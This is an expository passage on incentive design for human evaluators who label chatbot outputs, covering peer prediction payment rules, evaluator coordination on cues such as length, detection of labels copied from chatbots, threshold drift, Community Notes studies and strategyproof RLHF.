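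Here the left side is 0.24 and the right side is 0.16. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality guarantees this result whenever the evaluators of an output are interchangeable, so that each verdict is an independent draw from the same population. The requester estimates how common matches are from outputs that the evaluator being paid did not label, which requires many outputs in total. With enough outputs, honesty pays at least about as well as any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy. The theorem doesn't rule out better-paid equilibria in which people use different strategies.

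The units differ between the rows below, so the last two columns are comparable only within a row.

| Rule | What it needs | Two honest evaluators earn | Two who approve everything earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | One shared output, and mistakes rarer than either kind of output | 0.68 | 1 |
| Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, with quadratic scoring | One shared output and known probabilities | 0.81 | 0.95 |
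| Subtraction rule | A few similar outputs and positively correlated verdicts | 0.065 | 0 |
| Determinant rule | At least four similar shared outputs | 0.004 | 0 |
| Square-root rule | Many similar outputs in total and interchangeable evaluators | 1.08 | 1 |

### When evaluators don't care about average pay

The guarantees above can fail if a requester gives a bonus only to evaluators whose score passes a threshold, or if an evaluator cares mostly about the biggest payment. Under the square-root rule, the biggest payment is for matching on "reject". An honest evaluator gets it 10% of the time, and one who rejects everything gets it 26% of the time. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues make this point about a related rule and show that correlated agreement has a similar weakness.

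One remedy is to turn the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, as with known-answer payments, but this makes pay depend more on luck. For yes-or-no labels, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues propose a simpler rule that fixes how many approvals count towards pay. If an evaluator approves too many outputs, the requester flips some approvals at random before paying for plain agreement. With a quota of 74 approvals in 100, someone who approves everything has 26 approvals flipped and matches an honest colleague about 62% of the time, so reading the outputs pays better. The rule works for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, provided evaluators' verdicts are positively correlated. In most of their tests on yes-or-no labels, a quota of half approvals and half rejections distinguished effort from carelessness better than the other rules with the same guarantee.

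### Agreeing on length instead of quality

All of these rules reward evaluators for basing their answers on the same information about an output, even if that information isn't about quality. Suppose half of the outputs are longer than 300 words, and two evaluators approve the long ones and reject the short ones. Their answers always match on the same output and match half the time on different outputs, so the subtraction rule pays them 0.5 points per output, almost eight times what honest evaluators earn. Even two people who never made a mistake would earn only 0.18, because acceptable outputs are so common. The determinant and square-root rules also pay more for judging by length than for judging honestly.

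An evaluator who starts judging outputs by length gains nothing if everyone else is honest and length is unrelated to quality. But if more than about 11% of colleagues already judge by length, doing the same pays better than honesty, even without counting the time it saves. Evaluators can pass that threshold without talking to each other if a cue such as length is obvious enough.

Shnayder and colleagues call this a seemingly pervasive problem, and say that earlier models assumed it did not occur. Their examples are students who grade essays by length or by syllables per word, and people who label images by the colour of the top-left pixel. Correlated agreement is safe only if the intended verdicts correlate strongly enough between evaluators, and vary enough between outputs, that reporting them pays more than reporting any cue. This condition is hard to meet with a good chatbot, because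 most of its answers deserve the same label while their length and format vary a lot.

Randomizing the order doesn't help, because the cue is part of the output. Shnayder and colleagues mention a proposal by Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown to check a random fraction of labels against correct ones, but this brings back the cost of known-answer checks. A requester could at least test how well length and formatting predict each evaluator's labels, although some honest evaluators will also prefer longer answers.

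### What people do with these rules

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, ran the first controlled online experiment on a peer prediction rule. Participants played a repeated game with each other in real time, and the researchers used a statistical model to infer each player's strategy from their sequence of reports. Players coordinated on uninformative answers and did not move towards the truthful equilibrium, even in versions where some of the uninformative equilibria were unattractive or didn't exist. Without peer payments, most players were consistently truthful.

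Gao and colleagues conclude that peer payments may do harm when telling the truth takes about as much effort as being strategic. This is the case for an evaluator who has already read an output, and a flat fee might get an honest label from them. The case for peer payments is stronger when the main problem is getting evaluators to read the outputs. Evaluators who work alone and see only an occasional total would also find it harder to coordinate than the players in the game, who had repeated chances to learn what others were doing.

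But Shnayder and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Faltings, Pu and Tran in which uninformative equilibria did not appear to be a problem. People in that study could give many different answers, which makes it harder to settle on the same one without communicating. An approve-or-reject label offers only two, and when most outputs are good, "approve" is the obvious choice. The successful bonus in Ho and colleagues' spelling experiment also depended on other people's answers, but it is hard to match someone else's list of mistakes without reading the article.

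Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes simulated people who gradually adopt whichever strategy pays best, and found that honesty was much more stable under rules that make it the best-paid strategy. That is a reason to prefer the newer rules, but simulated learners respond to small differences in average pay that real evaluators may never notice. Honesty earns an average of only 0.065 points more per output than blind approval, and scores vary by a whole point, so an evaluator would need a long time to learn from experience that reading the outputs earns more. They would have to trust the requester's assurance that it does, and the experiments on belief reports showed that explaining the incentives can make people less honest.

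### Exposing labels copied from a chatbot

A language model's opinion is another cue that takes little effort to use. If two evaluators paste every output into the same chatbot and copy its verdict, their labels will match far more often than chance, even when the chatbot is wrong. If the chatbot is right only 70% of the time and gives both of them identical answers, the subtraction rule pays them 0.45 points per output, about seven times what two honest readers earn.

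*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts correlated agreement to this problem. The requester has a model label the outputs too, sorts them into those the model approves and those it rejects, and applies the rule separately to each group. The penalty then compares only outputs the model labelled the same way. Someone who copies that model's labels gives the same answer throughout a group and earns nothing. Honest readers still earn 0.061 points in the example, instead of 0.065, because they notice things the model missed.

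In practice, copied labels will be somewhat less uniform, because a model can answer differently each time and the requester may not know which model people use. Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested five models on two sets of human labels. One set came from workers who judged whether social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, and the other from people who compared pairs of chatbot answers, so neither involved approving single outputs. Sorting by a second set of labels from the same model reduced the correlation between copied and human labels but did not remove it. The reduction was still enough to make human labels more strongly correlated with each other than with the model's. Sorting by a different model's labels often worked much less well.

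To test whether the scores could detect cheating, the researchers replaced some workers with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4's labels, answered at random, or usually gave the most common label. The table shows the average chance that a randomly chosen original worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat, where 50% is no better than guessing.

| Labels | Plain agreement | Correlated agreement | Correlated agreement, sorted by GPT-4's labels |
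|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 66% | 84% | 85% |
| Offensive comments | 80% | 92% | 94% |
| Toxic comments | 60% | 89% | 91% |
| Comparisons of chatbot answers | 65% | 70% | 85% |

The gain was large only for the comparisons, where cheats who copied GPT-4 could otherwise pass as honest evaluators. When few people copied, or when they used different models, older statistical methods also worked well because the copiers stood out. Having the model label half of the items was enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement in almost every case. A requester who doesn't know which model people use can calculate a score for each likely model and keep the lowest.

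These figures probably overstate how well the method works on real evaluators. The researchers had to treat every original worker as honest, and a real cheat might read some outputs and combine their own verdict with the chatbot's. The method's guarantee covers people who copy or guess on some outputs and answer honestly on the rest, but the data did not meet the stronger conditions needed to cover every way of combining a person's verdict with the chatbot's. Some original workers scored below the average cheat, so withholding pay based on the score alone would punish honest people.

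The method also depends on human evaluators having information that the model's answers don't contain. In the example, honest evaluators earn 0.04 points after sorting if the chatbot is right 90% of the time, and nothing if it is always right, like the people who copy it. Zhang, Pang and colleagues warn that when models greatly outperform people, any remaining agreement among the human labels may reflect shared mistakes. The models they tested, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old, so a requester would have to repeat the comparison with the chatbots its evaluators use today.

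### From pairs to single outputs

Much of the interest in paying for AI feedback concerns comparisons rather than single labels. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model evaluators who compare two outputs and choose both how much effort to put in and whether to report honestly. They want a payment rule that makes honest reporting an equilibrium, prevents uninformed labelling from being one, and rewards effort. They propose Acyclic Peer Agreement and hope to prove that it has all three properties.

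Those aims apply equally to approve-or-reject labels, and so does the model's separation of effort from honesty. The rule itself may not transfer, because it seems from its name to rely on evaluators who prefer answer A to B and B to C also preferring A to C. Approve-or-reject labels judge each output separately, so they can't be checked for this kind of consistency.

Comparisons also make the problem easier because a requester can shuffle the two answers separately for each evaluator, making the better one equally likely to appear first or second. Two honest evaluators who are each right 80% of the time will then choose the same answer 68% of the time, while someone who always clicks on the first answer will match a colleague only 50% of the time. Even paying for simple agreement therefore rewards reading the answers. Single outputs have no order to shuffle, and the better the model, the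 safer it is to approve everything. Shuffling doesn't stop evaluators from coordinating on a cue, though, because two who always choose the longer answer will match every time, whatever the order.

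## Why peer payments move the line between acceptable and unacceptable

Most proofs about peer payments treat an evaluator's private view as a yes or a no rather than a graded judgement compared with a bar. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) works out which bars evaluators would keep using under several peer payment rules. For most bars a requester might choose, evaluators can earn more by using a different one.

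### What a colleague thinks of a borderline output

In the model, each evaluator privately gives an output a quality score, which can be any number, and approves the output if the score is above a bar, τ. Two evaluators' scores for the same output are related but not identical.

Whether a bar lasts depends on two quantities. F(τ) is the share of all outputs that an evaluator scores at or below τ, which is the overall rejection rate if everyone uses τ as the bar. G(τ) is the chance that a colleague scores an output at or below τ, and so rejects it, given that the evaluator found it borderline and scored it at exactly τ.

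Under plain agreement, an evaluator does best to give whichever label a colleague is more likely to give. They will keep using the bar τ only if a borderline output leaves them indifferent, which means

G(τ) = 1/2

Under the subtraction rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh, rejecting an output earns the chance that a colleague rejects it, minus the chance that the colleague rejects a random output. Approving it earns the same amount with the opposite sign. An evaluator should therefore reject an output whenever a colleague is more likely than usual to reject it, and the bar lasts only if

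G(τ) = F(τ)

Frongillo et al. prove that these conditions are necessary if an evaluator's beliefs about colleagues change smoothly with their own score. The conditions are also sufficient if a higher score always makes a colleague less likely to reject.

A bar that meets the condition can still be unstable. Suppose colleagues' bar slips slightly below τ. Under the subtraction rule, it will recover if G is greater than F at the lower bar, because evaluators will prefer to reject borderline outputs. So a bar is stable if G − F falls through zero as the bar rises. If G − F instead rises through zero, a small slip grows.

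### A worked example

Suppose quality scores follow a standard bell curve, two evaluators' scores for the same output have a correlation of 0.6, and the requester wants a bar of −1. Evaluators should then approve 84% of outputs.

Someone who gives an output a score of x expects a colleague's score to be about 0.6x, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. If colleagues use the bar τ, then

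P(colleague rejects | x) = Φ((τ − 0.6x) / 0.8)

For an output exactly at the requested bar, x and τ are both −1, and the chance that a peer rejects it is Φ(−0.5), or 31%. Under plain agreement, the evaluator should approve it because 31% is below 50%, so this rule lowers the bar. Under the subtraction rule, the evaluator should reject it because 31% is above the overall rejection rate of 16%, so this rule raises the bar.

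To find how far it moves, we look for the score at which the evaluator is indifferent. Under plain agreement this requires −1 − 0.6x = 0, so x = −1/0.6 = −1.67. Under the subtraction rule it requires (−1 − 0.6x)/0.8 = −1, so x = −0.2/0.6 = −0.33. If everyone adopts the new bar, the same calculation applies again:

| | Plain agreement: bar | Outputs approved | Subtraction rule: bar | Outputs approved |
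|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | −1 | 84% | −1 | 84% |
| First reply | −1.67 | 95% | −0.33 | 63% |
| Second reply | −2.78 | 99.7% | −0.11 | 54% |
| Third reply | −4.63 | 99.9998% | −0.04 | 51% |

Each step divides the bar by 0.6 under plain agreement and by 3 under the subtraction rule. The paper's general formulas give the same multipliers. Evaluators end up approving everything under plain agreement and half of the outputs under the subtraction rule, however good the model is.

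Evaluators are unlikely to all recalculate their best bar at the same time, so Frongillo and colleagues let a small share of them update at each step. They treat the resulting mix of bars as a single average bar and acknowledge that this is an approximation. If a tenth of the evaluators in the example update each week, after ten weeks the bar is about −0.5 under the subtraction rule and −1.9 under plain agreement. The approval rate falls from 84% to 69% under the subtraction rule and rises to 97% under plain agreement, although the quality of the outputs hasn't changed.

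Evaluators have a fairly large incentive to move the bar. If everyone uses the requested bar, each evaluator earns an average of 0.095 points per output under the subtraction rule. An evaluator who switches to a bar of −0.33 earns 0.122, or 29% more. If everyone moves to the median, they each earn 0.205. They can end up there without understanding the formula, as long as they notice which habits earn more points.

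### Why the earlier proofs miss this

With only two private verdicts, the subtraction rule passes the usual test in this example. On average, evaluators who score an output below −1 think a colleague is 46% likely to reject it, and those who score it above −1 think the chance is 10%. The overall rejection rate of 16% lies between the two, so each group does best to report its own verdict.

But the 10% is an average over excellent and barely acceptable outputs. An evaluator who scores an output just above −1 thinks the chance of rejection is nearly 31%, and earns more by rejecting it. A proof that assumes evaluators have yes-or-no views therefore shows that they will report honestly when they know only which side of a bar an output falls on, but not that they will keep the requester's bar when they can see how close the output is to it.

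Plain agreement can pass the two-verdict test and fail in the same way. In an example from Frongillo and colleagues, where the bar is slightly above the median, evaluators who approve an output think, on average, that a colleague is 64% likely to agree, and those who reject it think 69%. Yet an evaluator whose score is just above the bar thinks a colleague is only 48% likely to approve, and so expects to earn more by rejecting.

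More complicated rules have similar problems. The determinant rule pays according to the square of the quantity that sets the subtraction rule's average score. The same bar therefore maximises both, and the first reply is again −0.33. The small-group version of Prelec's truth serum gives a first reply of −0.49, which slows the drift, but the bar still ends at the median.

The result for the determinant rule also assumes that evaluators apply one bar to every output, but they can sometimes earn more by choosing each label in light of their others. Suppose everyone uses the median as their bar, and the second batch contains a terrible output and one slightly below the bar. An evaluator who honestly rejects both earns nothing, because the rule pays only if each batch contains both labels. If the first batch had one clearly good and one clearly bad output, approving the slightly weak one risks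 almost no pay and earns some whenever a colleague approves it too, which happens roughly 30% of the time.

### What depends on the bell curve

The multipliers, the single resting point and the 50% approval rate all depend on assuming a bell curve. The conditions on G apply much more generally. Approving everything is also an equilibrium under all of these rules, whatever the distribution. Under plain agreement, this equilibrium is stable if an evaluator who gives an output an extremely high or low score expects a colleague's score to be less extreme. Under the subtraction rule, a similar assumption about extreme scores makes approving everything unstable and guarantees at least one stable bar between the extremes.

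The position of that stable bar depends on how output quality is distributed. When Frongillo and colleagues simulated lopsided distributions, the bar moved towards the longer tail. If a good chatbot produces many decent answers and a long tail of bad ones, evaluators would therefore approve more than half of its outputs, but the requester still couldn't choose how many.

The requester has more choice about where to set the bar when outputs fall into distinct clusters. With three clusters, such as good answers, answers that lack a warning and dangerous answers, the subtraction rule can sustain a bar in either gap if evaluators' scores are precise enough. With two clusters, it sustains only one bar. Plain agreement can also sustain a bar between two well-separated clusters, a case close to the original assumption that evaluators have only two views.

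The two-curve model from signal detection theory provides a second check. In it, an evaluator's average pay under the subtraction rule is proportional to J, the gap between their approval rates for acceptable and unacceptable outputs. J is highest when the cut-off is midway between the curves, whatever the base rate, the stakes or the colleagues' cut-offs. With this cut-off, the evaluator with d′ = 1.5 and 10% unacceptable outputs approves 72% of outputs.

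That suits a requester who considers a false approval nine times as bad as a false rejection. But the subtraction rule leads to a 72% approval rate even if 96% or 54% would be right for the requester's stakes. Under plain agreement, evaluators who start at the midpoint do best by moving to a 96% approval rate. Once everyone has done that, they do best by approving everything.

It doesn't help much if evaluators think in a few grades instead of on a continuous scale. With seven private grades and fairly noisy judgements, the only informative bars that last under the subtraction rule are just above and just below the middle grade.

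### Anticipating the consensus on Community Notes

These results come from proofs and simulations, not from observing evaluators. Community Notes, the moderation system on the social network X (formerly Twitter), provides some evidence of how people behave when agreement matters. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm displays notes that get good ratings from people who usually disagree.

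In September 2022 Twitter introduced a score called Rating Impact, which rises when a contributor's rating matches a note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't. Twitter announced that new contributors would start at zero and could write notes once they reached five. The reward is a privilege instead of money, but it resembles paying raters simply for agreeing, because it makes no deduction for matches that would have happened anyway.

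Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, model a contributor who wants to give their own view but also wants to match the expected outcome. The penalty for missing either target grows with the square of the distance, so the best rating is a weighted average:

rating = w × own view + (1 − w) × expected consensus

Someone whose own view is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, who expects a consensus of 0.8 and gives their own view a weight (w) of 0.6, will report 0.44. The model assumes that w is lower for controversial notes. If w is always 1, the platform's algorithm recovers how helpful each note is, given enough notes and raters. If w is lower, some of its estimates remain wrong however many people rate. The algorithm also mistakes some moderate members of the minority for members of the majority.

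This model assumes that people want to conform, whereas Frongillo and colleagues derive that desire from the payment rule in their model with a bar. This model also describes people moving towards the consensus they expect, rather than towards whichever bar pays best.

The audit used public data to reconstruct where each contributor stood relative to the two main camps before and after 1 October 2022. The minority's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and the remaining members were closer to the centre. Contributors who were active before the change moved towards the majority more than newcomers did. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between a rating and how well the note matched the rater's viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of minority contributors' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other contributors.

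All of this fits strategic conformity, but other explanations are possible. The platform relaxed its definition of "helpful" at about the same time, and in October 2022 it began showing notes to all US users, which may have changed what people rated and how. Every contributor faced the new score, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. Alimohammadi and colleagues say their comparisons of controversial and uncontroversial topics are descriptive and don't identify the cause.

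A weaker link between viewpoint and ratings could also mean that contributors had started to judge notes more on their merits and less by which side the notes favoured, which is what the platform wanted. To distinguish this from conformity, researchers would need to know what contributors privately thought of the notes.

Any conformity to a visible decision is also incomplete. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that after notes were displayed, like-minded raters tended to rate them favourably, while raters with a different viewpoint tended to rate them unfavourably. The opposing ratings lowered the measured consensus on notes that would otherwise have seemed more helpful.

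### Holding the bar in place

One remedy is to have evaluators choose from more grades than the requester needs. Frongillo and colleagues suggest paying for these grades with correlated agreement, then merging them into "approve" and "reject". If only identical grades count as a match, evaluators whose judgements are any noisier than those in the example will stop using the middle of three grades. Counting neighbouring grades as a match avoids this but requires at least four grades.

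Solving the paper's equations for the evaluators in the example gives the approval rates the requester can choose from. With four grades, it can approve about 70%, 50% or 30% of outputs. With five, it can approve about 81%, 61%, 39% or 19%, so it can get close to the 84% it wants. But the payments still determine where one grade ends and the next begins, so a "2" may not match its definition in the instructions. The requester also has to know how noisy the judgements are to predict how many outputs each grade will contain.

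A requester could instead try to cancel the pull towards the median with a flat bonus for every approval. In the example, a bonus of 0.30 points makes evaluators indifferent between approving and rejecting at −1 again, and small departures from that bar correct themselves. But the bonus also rewards people who approve everything without reading, and blanket approval becomes a stable equilibrium. If the correlation between evaluators is really 0.3 instead of 0.6, the same bonus lowers the bar until everyone approves everything.

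Zheng and colleagues prove a general limit that explains this sensitivity. Suppose the same belief about a colleague should lead to "approve" in one situation and "reject" in another, while the colleague's overall approval rate is the same in both. Then no rule that scores each output separately can make honesty strictly best in both situations. For example, with an overall approval rate of 84%, an evaluator who thinks a colleague is 27% likely to reject an output should approve it if the correlation is 0.6 but reject it if the correlation is 0.3. A requester who doesn't know the correlation can't reward the right label in both cases.

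A requester who asks evaluators for a probability doesn't have to design payments around a particular bar for approval. Zheng and colleagues describe a peer payment rule by Kong and Schoenebeck that rewards evaluators for reporting how likely they think an output is to be acceptable. The requester must know the base rate, evaluators' errors must be independent, and their views must be informative enough about the output. Even then, people may not respond the way the theory predicts, as the experiments on belief reports showed.

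Known-answer questions give evaluators a target that doesn't move when their colleagues change their labels. These questions reveal a shift in the bar only if they include outputs near it. In the example, evaluators give a clearly good output an average score of 1. Someone using the requested bar approves it 99.9% of the time, and someone whose bar has moved to −0.33 still approves it 98% of the time. An output with an average score of −0.5 should also pass, but the first evaluator approves it 79% of the time and the second only 40%.

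Even an evaluator with the right bar gets that harder question wrong about a fifth of the time, so the requester should average over many such questions. The requester also needs a defensible answer to each one, which is hardest to find for outputs near the bar. Where experts disagree about which side of the bar an output belongs on, the requester has to decide what the bar is before paying anyone to apply it.

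A flat fee gives evaluators no reason to move their bar, but it doesn't reward them for reading the outputs. The requester could add a peer score and use it only to identify people whose labels are uninformative, without paying more for higher scores. In the example, this check would need about 600 outputs per person to distinguish someone who keeps the requested bar from someone who approves everything, with error rates of around 2%. Evaluators who worried about failing the check would still have some incentive to move their bar.

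Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest judging Community Notes contributors by how predictable their ratings are, after allowing for their viewpoint and general leniency, instead of by whether they match the outcome. Contributors who consistently disagree with the majority would then keep their influence. Giving more weight to predictable raters reduced the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28%, and the mean error by 6%. They leave open whether it would also make people more honest. Someone who rated every note purely by its politics would also be very predictable, and could gain influence without reading the notes carefully.

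## Evaluators and organisers who want to steer the model

Some evaluators choose labels to influence what the trained model will do. The contractor who picked the worst output to sabotage the training is an extreme case. A milder one is an evaluator who thinks chatbots give too many warnings, and approves the ibuprofen answer to discourage them despite knowing that it lacks a warning the guidelines require. Paying for accuracy may not stop such evaluators. If the requester offers a $7.50 bonus for a correct label but checks only one label in ten, a false approval costs the evaluator 75 cents on average. Someone with strong political views, or a company with a product to promote, may be willing to lose that much to influence the model.

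### Pulling on an average

Suppose five evaluators rate, from 0 to 1, how acceptable it is for a chatbot to give short answers without warnings, and the requester trains the model on the average. Their honest ratings are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7, which average 0.38. Each evaluator wants the average to be as close as possible to their own view. The one who thinks 0.6 is right can raise the average to 0.46 by reporting 1.

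The others can do the same. If everyone who finds the average too low reports 1 and everyone who finds it too high reports 0, the requester receives three zeros and two ones, and the average is 0.40. Nobody can then do better by changing only their own rating. *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) describes the general result, which Renault and Trannoy proved in 2005. When everyone has a different ideal, there is exactly one equilibrium, and in it at most one person reports anything other than an extreme. In our example the average hardly changes, but if the honest views were 0, 0.1, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, it would rise from 0.44 to 0.60.

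The requester could use the median instead, which is 0.3 in the original example. The evaluator who thinks 0.6 is right can't raise it, because it stays at 0.3 whether they report 0.6 or 1. They could only lower it, which they don't want. Honesty is therefore never worse than any other report, whatever the others do. But the median ignores how strongly the minority feels, so it would still be 0.3 if the two highest views were 0.9 and 1.

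Dropping the highest and lowest ratings before averaging may look like a good compromise. But Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, prove that people still do best to report extremes unless the rule discards everything except the median. For the five evaluators in the example, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Result if everyone is honest | Result if everyone is strategic |
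|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Average without the highest and lowest | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Louis and colleagues also tested these three rules in a laboratory with groups of five people. Using the median made participants noticeably more honest, while dropping the extremes made people with extreme views only slightly more honest.

In Puppe and Rollmann's experiment, 120 people in groups of five divided a budget among three projects. They made more honest proposals under a version of the median than under the average, and the groups earned more in total. But participants who couldn't affect the result often didn't bother to be honest, so removing the reason to lie may not be enough to get honest answers.

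### What a yes-or-no label prevents

Evaluators can't exaggerate how strongly they favour an output with an approve-or-reject label, because slight approval and strong approval are recorded the same way. A majority vote is also the median of the labels when they are coded as zeros and ones. An evaluator who cares only about the recorded label for one output therefore does best to report their own view.

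But a model learns from many labels at once. Suppose the same five evaluators each label 100 short answers, and honestly approve 10, 20, 30, 60 and 70 of them. The overall approval rate is 38%. The evaluator who honestly approves 60 can lower their standard and approve all 100, which raises the rate to 46%, just as reporting 1 did with graded ratings.

This kind of exaggeration takes more lies. The evaluator has to give 40 labels that contradict their own judgement, and some may be on known-answer questions, where the requester can detect a false label, whereas nobody could prove that a rating of 1 should have been 0.6. But a careful manipulator will lie only about contested outputs, for which the requester has no correct label.

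*Algorithms for strategyproof classification* (Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2012) studies yes-or-no labels from people who care about the resulting classifier, such as managers training a shared spam filter. In an example adapted from the paper, one evaluator labels three jokes and honestly approves two. Another labels two jokes and rejects both. The requester will set a filter to allow all such jokes or block them all, whichever agrees with more labels. Honest labels give three rejections and two approvals, so the filter blocks the jokes, and the first evaluator disagrees with that result for two of their three jokes. If they also falsely approve the third joke, the filter allows all the jokes, and they disagree with the result for only one.

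An evaluator who labels a single joke can't gain this way, since a false label only helps the side they oppose. Limiting how many labels each person gives on a topic therefore reduces the opportunity to manipulate, but requires more evaluators.

### The cost of a rule nobody can manipulate

A rule is strategyproof if no evaluator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Meir and colleagues give a simple strategyproof rule for choosing between allowing and blocking. The requester works out which option each evaluator's labels favour, then counts all of that person's labels as votes for that option. In the joke example, the first evaluator's three labels count as approvals, so the filter allows the jokes and the evaluator has no reason to lie.

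The result contradicts three of the five honest labels, while blocking the jokes would have contradicted only two. In the worst case, this rule contradicts three times as many labels as the better option. That happens when people who only barely favour allowing supply just over half of the labels. The filter then allows the outputs even though little more than a quarter of all labels are approvals. Meir and colleagues prove that no strategyproof rule can guarantee less than three times the minimum without using chance. A rule that picks between the options at random, with suitable odds, can guarantee an average of twice the minimum.

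Choosing among more than two filters is harder because it resembles an election with several candidates. *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting* (2024) treats each person's labels as a ballot that marks every candidate they accept. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three candidates can win, the only strategyproof rule without chance is to let one fixed voter decide. That voter may disagree with everyone else, so the worst-case outcome gets worse as the number of voters grows. According to *Strategyproof Learning with Advice* (2024), the same happens with yes-or-no labels when the requester chooses among three ways of labelling the data.

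The requester can avoid this growth with a lottery, picking one evaluator at random and fitting the filter to that person's labels alone. Nobody then gains by lying, and if everyone has labelled the same outputs, the expected number of contradicted labels is at most three times the minimum. But few requesters would want to train a medical chatbot on the labels of one randomly chosen person. The lottery is also not exactly strategyproof when the filter has to judge outputs that nobody labelled, because an evaluator might lie to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

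### Pretending to care about something else

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) extend this analysis to RLHF in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their results concern pairwise comparisons, not approve-or-reject labels. They assume that each evaluator values an output according to a weighted sum of its features, and that the requester wants the model that maximises collective welfare, the average value across evaluators.

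They show that two recent methods, both designed for evaluators with different preferences, are vulnerable to misreporting. In an example adapted from theirs, one evaluator cares only about brevity and the other only about warmth. Balanced answers are worth 0.5 to each, for a total of 1. Terse answers are worth 0.75 to the first and nothing to the second. A method that maximises the total chooses balanced answers. But if the first evaluator makes choices as though they disliked warmth, balanced answers seem to be worth nothing to them. The apparent total is then 0.5 for balanced answers and 0.75 for terse ones, so the method trains the model to give terse answers.

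A single evaluator can do far more damage by pretending to care strongly about a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose only one possible model uses a lot of bullet points, and it also has a trivial advantage that this evaluator likes. The evaluator claims to want bullet points as strongly as all the other evaluators combined want what they prefer. The method then chooses the bullet-point model, which is worth almost nothing to anyone. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this can reduce collective welfare from nearly the maximum to nearly zero, however many honest evaluators there are. This is a constructed worst case, so it doesn't show how much harm is typical.

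Evaluators can exaggerate their preferences even in comparisons, which are also yes-or-no answers. The standard statistical model estimates the strength of a preference from how consistent it is. Someone who chooses warmer answers 73% of the time appears to have a mild preference for warmth, and someone who chooses them 98% of the time appears to have one four times as strong. An evaluator with a mild preference can therefore make it look strong by choosing the warmer answer every time. This should also work with approve-or-reject labels if the requester uses each person's labels to estimate how much they value each feature.

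The paper also uses voting theory to prove that any fully strategyproof method can produce a model *k* times worse than the best possible one, where *k* is the number of evaluators. Suppose there are ten evaluators and the method always follows one of them. That person's favourite model may be worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the other nine, while their second favourite is worth nearly 1 to all ten. The method picks the favourite, for a total value of about 1 instead of about 10. More data doesn't help, because the problem remains even if the requester knows the reported preferences exactly.

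To get around this, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions and settle for an approximate guarantee. Their method estimates each evaluator's weight on each feature, takes each feature's median weight, and trains the model that does best under a cautious reading of these uncertain estimates. If three evaluators give warmth weights of 0, 1 and 1, the median stays at 1 even if the first pretends theirs is −1.

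If the weights were exact, honesty would be each evaluator's best strategy. But the requester estimates them from a limited number of comparisons, and because of estimation errors an evaluator can sometimes gain from a small lie. The most an evaluator can gain shrinks in proportion to √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of features and *n* the number of comparisons per evaluator, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The comparisons must also cover everything the model might be trained to do, since a liar could push the model in any direction. The model approaches the best possible one as the numbers of evaluators and comparisons grow, provided each person makes enough comparisons.

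The most demanding assumption is that the requester can adjust every feature of the model's behaviour independently. Real features are often linked. Adding a warning to the ibuprofen answer makes it longer, so an evaluator who wants fewer warnings could still gain by pretending to hate long answers.

The conflict between honesty and welfare should carry over to approve-or-reject labels, because it comes from people wanting different models rather than from the format of the question. Meir and colleagues found a similar conflict when they studied yes-or-no labels. The guarantee for the median method doesn't carry over automatically, because someone who approves few outputs may dislike their features or have a high standard for approval. The method would have to estimate that standard as well.

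Payments can also align evaluators' interests with the group's. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups, such as hospitals, that share one model and report their preferences as reward models, and proposes charging each group for the loss its report causes the others. In the brevity example, the first evaluator's lie would lower the model's value to the second by 0.5, so the liar would pay 0.5 for a model worth 0.75 to them and end up with 0.25. If they were honest, they would get 0.5 and pay nothing. This could suit paying customers, but a requester can't realistically charge the people it hires to label outputs.

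### Bad-faith raters in Community Notes

One person trying to manipulate an average of thousands of people's judgements has little influence, but an organised group may have much more. The best evidence on group size comes from simulations of Community Notes, X's moderation system. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the platform's public algorithm on about 1.8 million simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. They matched the mix of ratings and their distribution across notes and raters to real data.

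The algorithm attributes each rating to the rater's general leniency, the note's helpfulness, and how well the note's viewpoint matches the rater's. It publishes notes it estimates to be helpful enough and not too one-sided. It also ignores raters who agree with its decisions less than two-thirds of the time.

When about 12% of raters gave bad ratings to every helpful note, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. When there were fewer of these raters, the filter for inaccurate raters removed most of them. Above that level, they shifted the consensus so far that they no longer looked inaccurate, and the filter stopped working.

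Raters who targeted only one side's helpful notes had to make up about 20% of all raters to suppress every one of those notes. Notes from the other side were unaffected. Suppressing 90% of the targeted notes took between 5% and 19% of raters. The share was lower when the raters were polarised, and when they mostly rated notes from one side, whether their own or the other.

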